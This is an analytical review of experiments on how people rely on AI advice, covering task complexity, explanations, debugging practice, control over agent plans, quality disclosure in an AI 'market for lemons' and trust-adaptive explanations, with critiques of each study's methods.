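Gadiraju and his colleagues adopted three kinds of complexity from the management scholar Robert Wood. Component complexity is the number of steps and pieces of information in a task. Coordinative complexity is how much these depend on one another, and dynamic complexity is how much they change while the person works. A loan application with twelve features has more component complexity than one with four. Coordinative complexity rises if the importance of an applicant's income depends on the size of the loan. Dynamic complexity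 rises if interest rates change during the assessment.

In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), the same three researchers varied complexity and uncertainty in a trip-planning experiment with 258 participants. They distinguished diagnostic tasks, in which people judge how things are now, from prognostic tasks, in which they predict what will happen. For example, deciding whether a loan applicant's documents meet a bank's rules is diagnostic, while deciding whether she will repay the loan is prognostic, and even an officer who knows everything in the file can get that prediction wrong.

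Participants relied on the AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in reliance. Relying on an AI for a hard task makes sense if the AI is better at it, but the difficulty also makes wrong advice harder to notice.

Some of the difference between diagnostic and prognostic tasks may also come from judging reliance by outcomes, since sound advice turns out wrong more often when the outcome is uncertain.

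### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

People now use one AI system for many tasks, and may judge it on one task by how it did on another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Choice independence means that a decision to use the AI for one task does not depend on how it performs on an unrelated one. In the experiment, 611 people made predictions in two tasks and chose which to hand over to an AI. They had a useful rule of thumb for one task and had to work out their own for the other.

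Participants violated choice independence because the AI's errors in one task affected how they relied on it in another. When the AI was better than they were at the familiar task, its systematic errors in the unfamiliar task made their reliance on it in the familiar one less appropriate. When the AI was better at the unfamiliar task, its errors in the familiar task made their reliance on it in the unfamiliar one more appropriate. Noticing those errors may have helped them see where they needed the AI.

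Biswas and colleagues measured the beliefs behind such choices. Their 240 participants worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The tasks were spotting grammatical errors (where the AI was right 30% of the time), planning a day trip (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

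Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a belief 10 percentage points higher began the next one about 3 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not help predict this starting belief once the researchers accounted for what the participant believed at the end of that task.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is strict, since a system that performs badly at one language task may well be worse at others, and participants could not know that the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy on each task in advance. But an officer who has seen an AI write excellent letters may still expect too much of its loan assessments.

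Such a mistake would matter less if people corrected it quickly. Under Bayes' rule, the amount by which one more answer should change someone's belief about the AI is

(outcome − current belief) / (*n*₀ + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including this one, and *n*₀ is the weight of the person's starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier answers. Someone who starts at 60% with a weight of nine should move up to 64% after one right answer or down to 54% after one wrong answer.

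Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian step (an estimated 0.52 of it). In this example, that means about 62% or 57%. The researchers had calculated each person's *n*₀ from their forecast of how far one right or wrong answer would change their mind, so participants moved less than their own forecasts implied. The estimate is approximate because many forecasts failed the researchers' checks, and random error in the rest would make people seem to learn more slowly than they did. Looser checks gave similar estimates, between 0.47 and 0.49.

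Participants handed over more decisions when they thought the AI was accurate and fewer when they were confident in themselves. With beliefs about the AI held constant, 10 more points of self-confidence lowered the odds of handing over a decision by about 14% in the reported results. The paper's introduction contradicts this, saying that self-confidence made no difference after that adjustment. Ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds by about 21%.

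This is better evidence than the logical reasoning study that confidence reduces reliance, because participants rated their confidence before each decision. It does not show that confident people under-relied, since they may have been more skilled and the AI was sometimes poor. In the grammar task, the AI was right 30% of the time, while guessing whether a sentence was correct would have been right about half the time. Declining the AI's help there was a good choice even for people who knew little about grammar.

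## Do explanations, practice or more control over the AI help?

To help people judge AI advice, Gadiraju and his colleagues have let them practise finding the AI's mistakes, given them explanations, let them inspect or correct the AI's work step by step, and told them how good each AI was. Most of these methods changed how much people relied on AI without making them much better at telling right advice from wrong. The clearest improvements came from telling people which of several AI systems to avoid and, in another group's work, from adjusting the help to how much a person trusted the AI at that moment.

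### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

The self-assessment tutorial showed people their own mistakes. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people look for the AI's mistakes instead, much as a programmer debugs code. They expected people who had searched for faults in the AI's answers and explanations to judge later advice more critically.

The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, with highlights on the ten words that had influenced it most. They judged two batches of ten reviews. The AI was right on eight in each batch, but participants did not know this. Between the batches, three of the four groups debugged the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected misleading highlights and said whether the AI's answer was right, then got feedback on both.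 The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

People who did the debugging exercise relied on the AI less afterwards, but not more appropriately. Their RAIR fell from 38% to 30%, their RSR from 64% to 61% and their accuracy from 67% to 63%. Their trust in the AI fell slightly, but not significantly. Across all four groups, participants thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, both before and after the exercise.

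He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression was part of the cause. RAIR fell from 43% to 29% in the group that started the exercise with the AI's worst cases, where both the answer and the highlights were poor. Nine people in that group went on to get at least 80% right without accepting all the advice, compared with 14 in the group that started with the best cases. The researchers also suggest that debugging made the highlights seem less plausible, and that people who overrated themselves were especially ready to dismiss the AI.

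However, the order of the cases made no significant difference, and the groups that debugged the AI did not change significantly more between batches than the group that did no debugging. The decline may therefore have had another cause, such as fatigue, since the study took 51 minutes on average.

The choice of cases may also have made the exercise less effective. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews but only a fifth of the others, so anyone who judged it by the exercise would have doubted it too much. The tutorial had the same flaw. A bank that trained its loan officers on the AI's most instructive failures would risk making them too doubtful as well, unless it also told them how rare such failures were.

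### Explanations that people can understand or question

Unlike practice, an explanation could help by giving people something to check in each case, but they have to understand it first. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) worked with concept-level explanations, which describe the AI's reasons in terms of recognisable features rather than raw data. In cancer diagnosis, for example, such an explanation might point to a mole's irregular border, which a layperson can see but may not know how to interpret.

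The researchers thought an analogy with everyday knowledge might fill that gap. For example, an analogy might compare an irregular border on a harmless mole to a polar bear in the savannah, something so out of place that it calls for another explanation. These analogies explained individual predictions, whereas those in the earlier loan experiment had explained the system's overall accuracy.

He and his co-authors found no quantitative support for the benefits they had expected. Participants' comments suggested that good analogies could help, but people with different experience understood the same analogy differently. This is a problem because analogies rely on shared knowledge to explain unfamiliar things. The researchers suggest tailoring analogies to the person.

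Letting people ask their own questions is another way to tailor an explanation. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who decided ten loan applications, on which the AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw the AI's advice without explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which features had mattered most, the smallest change to the application that would reverse the AI's advice, and what the AI would recommend if the user changed the applicant's details.

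Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat assistant. In the basic version, participants chose from scripted questions. The second also prompted them to compare the AI's reasons with the three features they had considered most important themselves. In the third, participants asked questions in their own words, and GPT-4, a large language model, answered them. The researchers expected the chats to engage people more, improve their understanding of the AI and so make their reliance on it more appropriate.

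| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat with comparison | Language model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answers matching the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

All four groups with explanations followed the AI more and were significantly worse at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. Only the scripted chat significantly raised RAIR compared with no explanation. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. No group did as well as the AI alone.

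People who used the language model had the lowest RSR, significantly lower than the dashboard group's. The researchers added the language model group after preregistering the study, so this comparison is more exploratory than the others. The RSR figures are also rough, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations.

The explanations had less effect on trust than on reliance. Compared with participants who had no explanations, those with the dashboard or either of the simpler chats found the AI more understandable and predictable, but they did not rate it significantly more reliable or report significantly more trust in it overall.

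He and his colleagues attribute the over-reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. Someone may feel sure that they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Similarly, a loan officer who has explored five kinds of explanation may feel that she understands the AI well enough to know when it is right.

Some of the results fit this account. People who thought they understood the AI better, or found its explanations more useful, tended to over-rely on it more. People who used the language model spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for people without explanations. Yet the features they named as most important matched the AI's ranking less well than those named by the other groups with explanations.

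But the researchers did not test the illusion directly. They could have asked participants to rate their understanding, explain how the AI reached a decision, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating would have revealed the illusion.

A simpler possibility is that reasons make advice more persuasive, whether or not people think they understand the system. An explanation that the AI approved a loan because of the applicant's high income can be accurate even if the applicant later defaults. It shows why the AI gave its answer, but the loan officer still has to work out whether that was a good reason.

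### Control over the AI's work

People might find it easier to check a complex answer part by part. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants checked factual claims with the help of an AI. One claim said that the General Agreement on Trade in Services was a treaty meant to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization were parties to it. The AI split this into three smaller claims, found relevant documents for each and judged each claim separately before giving an overall verdict.

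Participants who followed the same steps could see how the AI had divided the task and what evidence it had for each part. The researchers could therefore measure reliance on the final verdict, on the AI's answers to the smaller claims, and on the documents behind those answers. For example, a participant might correctly reject a verdict after noticing that the AI had misjudged one of the three parts.

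Judging a claim in steps rather than all at once did not improve accuracy or appropriate reliance overall, but it did help when the AI's advice was misleading. People who relied more appropriately on the intermediate steps also relied more appropriately on the final advice, although this may be because more careful participants did better at both. When the researchers tried to encourage more care by asking people to consider how useful each document was, people performed worse and relied on the AI less appropriately. Gadiraju and his colleagues suggest that the extra work overloaded them.

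The benefit with misleading advice is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because participants who worked in steps relied on the AI less in general. That alone would help them when the AI was wrong, even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers acknowledge that working in steps may cause under-reliance when people do not think enough about the steps.

Control matters more when the AI acts on a person's behalf. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a flight-booking service. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than those behind today's agents. It wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Some of the 248 participants could edit the plan, while the rest accepted it as it was. In both groups, some then let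 the agent carry out the plan alone, while others checked each action and could correct it.

Because the participants did not solve the tasks themselves first, the researchers could not calculate RAIR or RSR. Instead, they measured how often the agent completed the task correctly and whether participants trusted good plans and distrusted flawed ones.

Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans did not significantly improve their judgement. Gadiraju and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure made them seem trustworthy.

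Letting people edit the agent's plan could fix a flawed plan, but it could also make a good one worse. In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step and the agent could perform only one action per step. The task failed unless someone split the step, and participants who could edit the plan completed it 10% to 13% of the time. In another task, where the agent's plan for setting alarms was already correct, letting people edit it reduced success from 89–95% to 75–82%.

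Involving people in execution was less likely to do harm. In a task about planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, even though its plan was good. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when it worked alone and 22% to 23% of the time when people could correct its actions. The researchers conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. That conclusion rests largely on this task, the only one of the six in which involvement in execution significantly improved the outcome. Across all six tasks, the average success rate was 54% with no involvement and 56% when people were involved in both stages. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

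The researchers' way of scoring trust makes participants' judgement of the plans look worse than it was in one task and better in another. They asked participants whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct result, but compared the answers with the researchers' own rating of the plan. They rated the plan for paying a credit card bill as flawed, yet the agent working alone carried it out correctly 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. They gave the plan for the trip to Japan the top rating and counted trust in it as justified, although the agent working alone nearly always failed.

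### Telling people how good each AI is

In these experiments, people had to decide when to rely on a single AI. Outside the laboratory, they often choose between several systems without knowing which are good. Economists call a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons". In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau, Gadiraju and colleagues simulated such a market to test how much information about quality people need.

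The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about loans, hotel reviews and images of possible skin cancer. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Participants found out after each decision whether it was right, but a new set of systems then replaced the old one, so they could not find a good system and keep using it.

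Some participants got no information about the systems' quality. Under partial disclosure, others saw each system's accuracy score from a test. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, whose poor training data made them fail on new cases. If λ is the share of lemons, the chance that a system with a high score is good is

(1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3).

With three lemons in ten, this chance is 88%, and a person who picks any system with a high score can expect it to be right about 81% of the time. With six lemons, the expected accuracy falls to 65%, and with nine it falls to 34%. The researchers assumed people would get about 55% right on their own, so an average participant should use the scores to choose an AI in the first two markets and work alone in the third.

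Partial disclosure helped people choose better systems but did not significantly change how often they handed over decisions. Compared with no disclosure, they got about 1.2 more decisions right per ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. When there were nine, they still chose fewer lemons, but their results did not improve significantly. Many people still handed over decisions when they would have done better alone.

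Stating the AI's accuracy had made no difference in the earlier loan experiment, perhaps because people had to compare the AI with themselves to use the figure. In the market, they could use the scores to compare AIs with each other.

Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure with 30 people, only in the market with nine lemons. These participants also saw the quality of each system's training data and could identify the good systems with certainty. They got about three more decisions right in every ten than people without information. They handed only 58% of their decisions to an AI, even though they could always choose one that was right 90% of the time. By working alone on the rest, they lost about 18% of what they could have expected to earn by always using a good system.

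The researchers suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. They did not test these possible reasons separately. They also mention risk aversion, but people's stated willingness to take risks did not predict how often they used the AI. Whatever the reason, better information about the AI did not end under-reliance.

### Adjusting the remedy to the person

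The other Delft remedies mostly gave everyone in a group the same help, although some people rely on AI too much and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the help according to how much each person trusted the AI at the time. They tested laypeople on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. Participants worked through 30 problems, found out after each one whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

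These ratings helped predict the kind of mistake a person was likely to make next. When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons to believe the AI when their trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation reduced the mistakes they were meant to prevent and made decisions more accurate. People benefited less when they saw the explanations every time, and doctors in the study became less accurate when they always saw reasons to believe the AI.

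Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but the method also worked with a real language model on the science questions. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of the model's correct answers with the adaptive explanations and 65% without them. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers with the explanations and 56% without them. Since each question had two options, these figures mean that RAIR rose from 35% to 56% at low trust and RSR rose from 44% to 58% at high trust.

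Explanations helped, and so did a forced pause. In the science task, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice before they could give a final answer. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, even though it gave them no new information. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

These results are more encouraging than those from Delft, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The researchers also compared moments of high or low trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those moments. For example, someone whose trust recovered after a helpful explanation would drop out of the low-trust comparison. Accuracy also generally improved across all disagreements with the AI, though by less, so this problem is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

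The method also depends on information that many workplaces lack. Participants learned the right answer after every problem and then reported their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record instead. Their best estimates correlated with the reported ratings at only about 0.5 and often missed the moments of very high or low trust when help was most useful.
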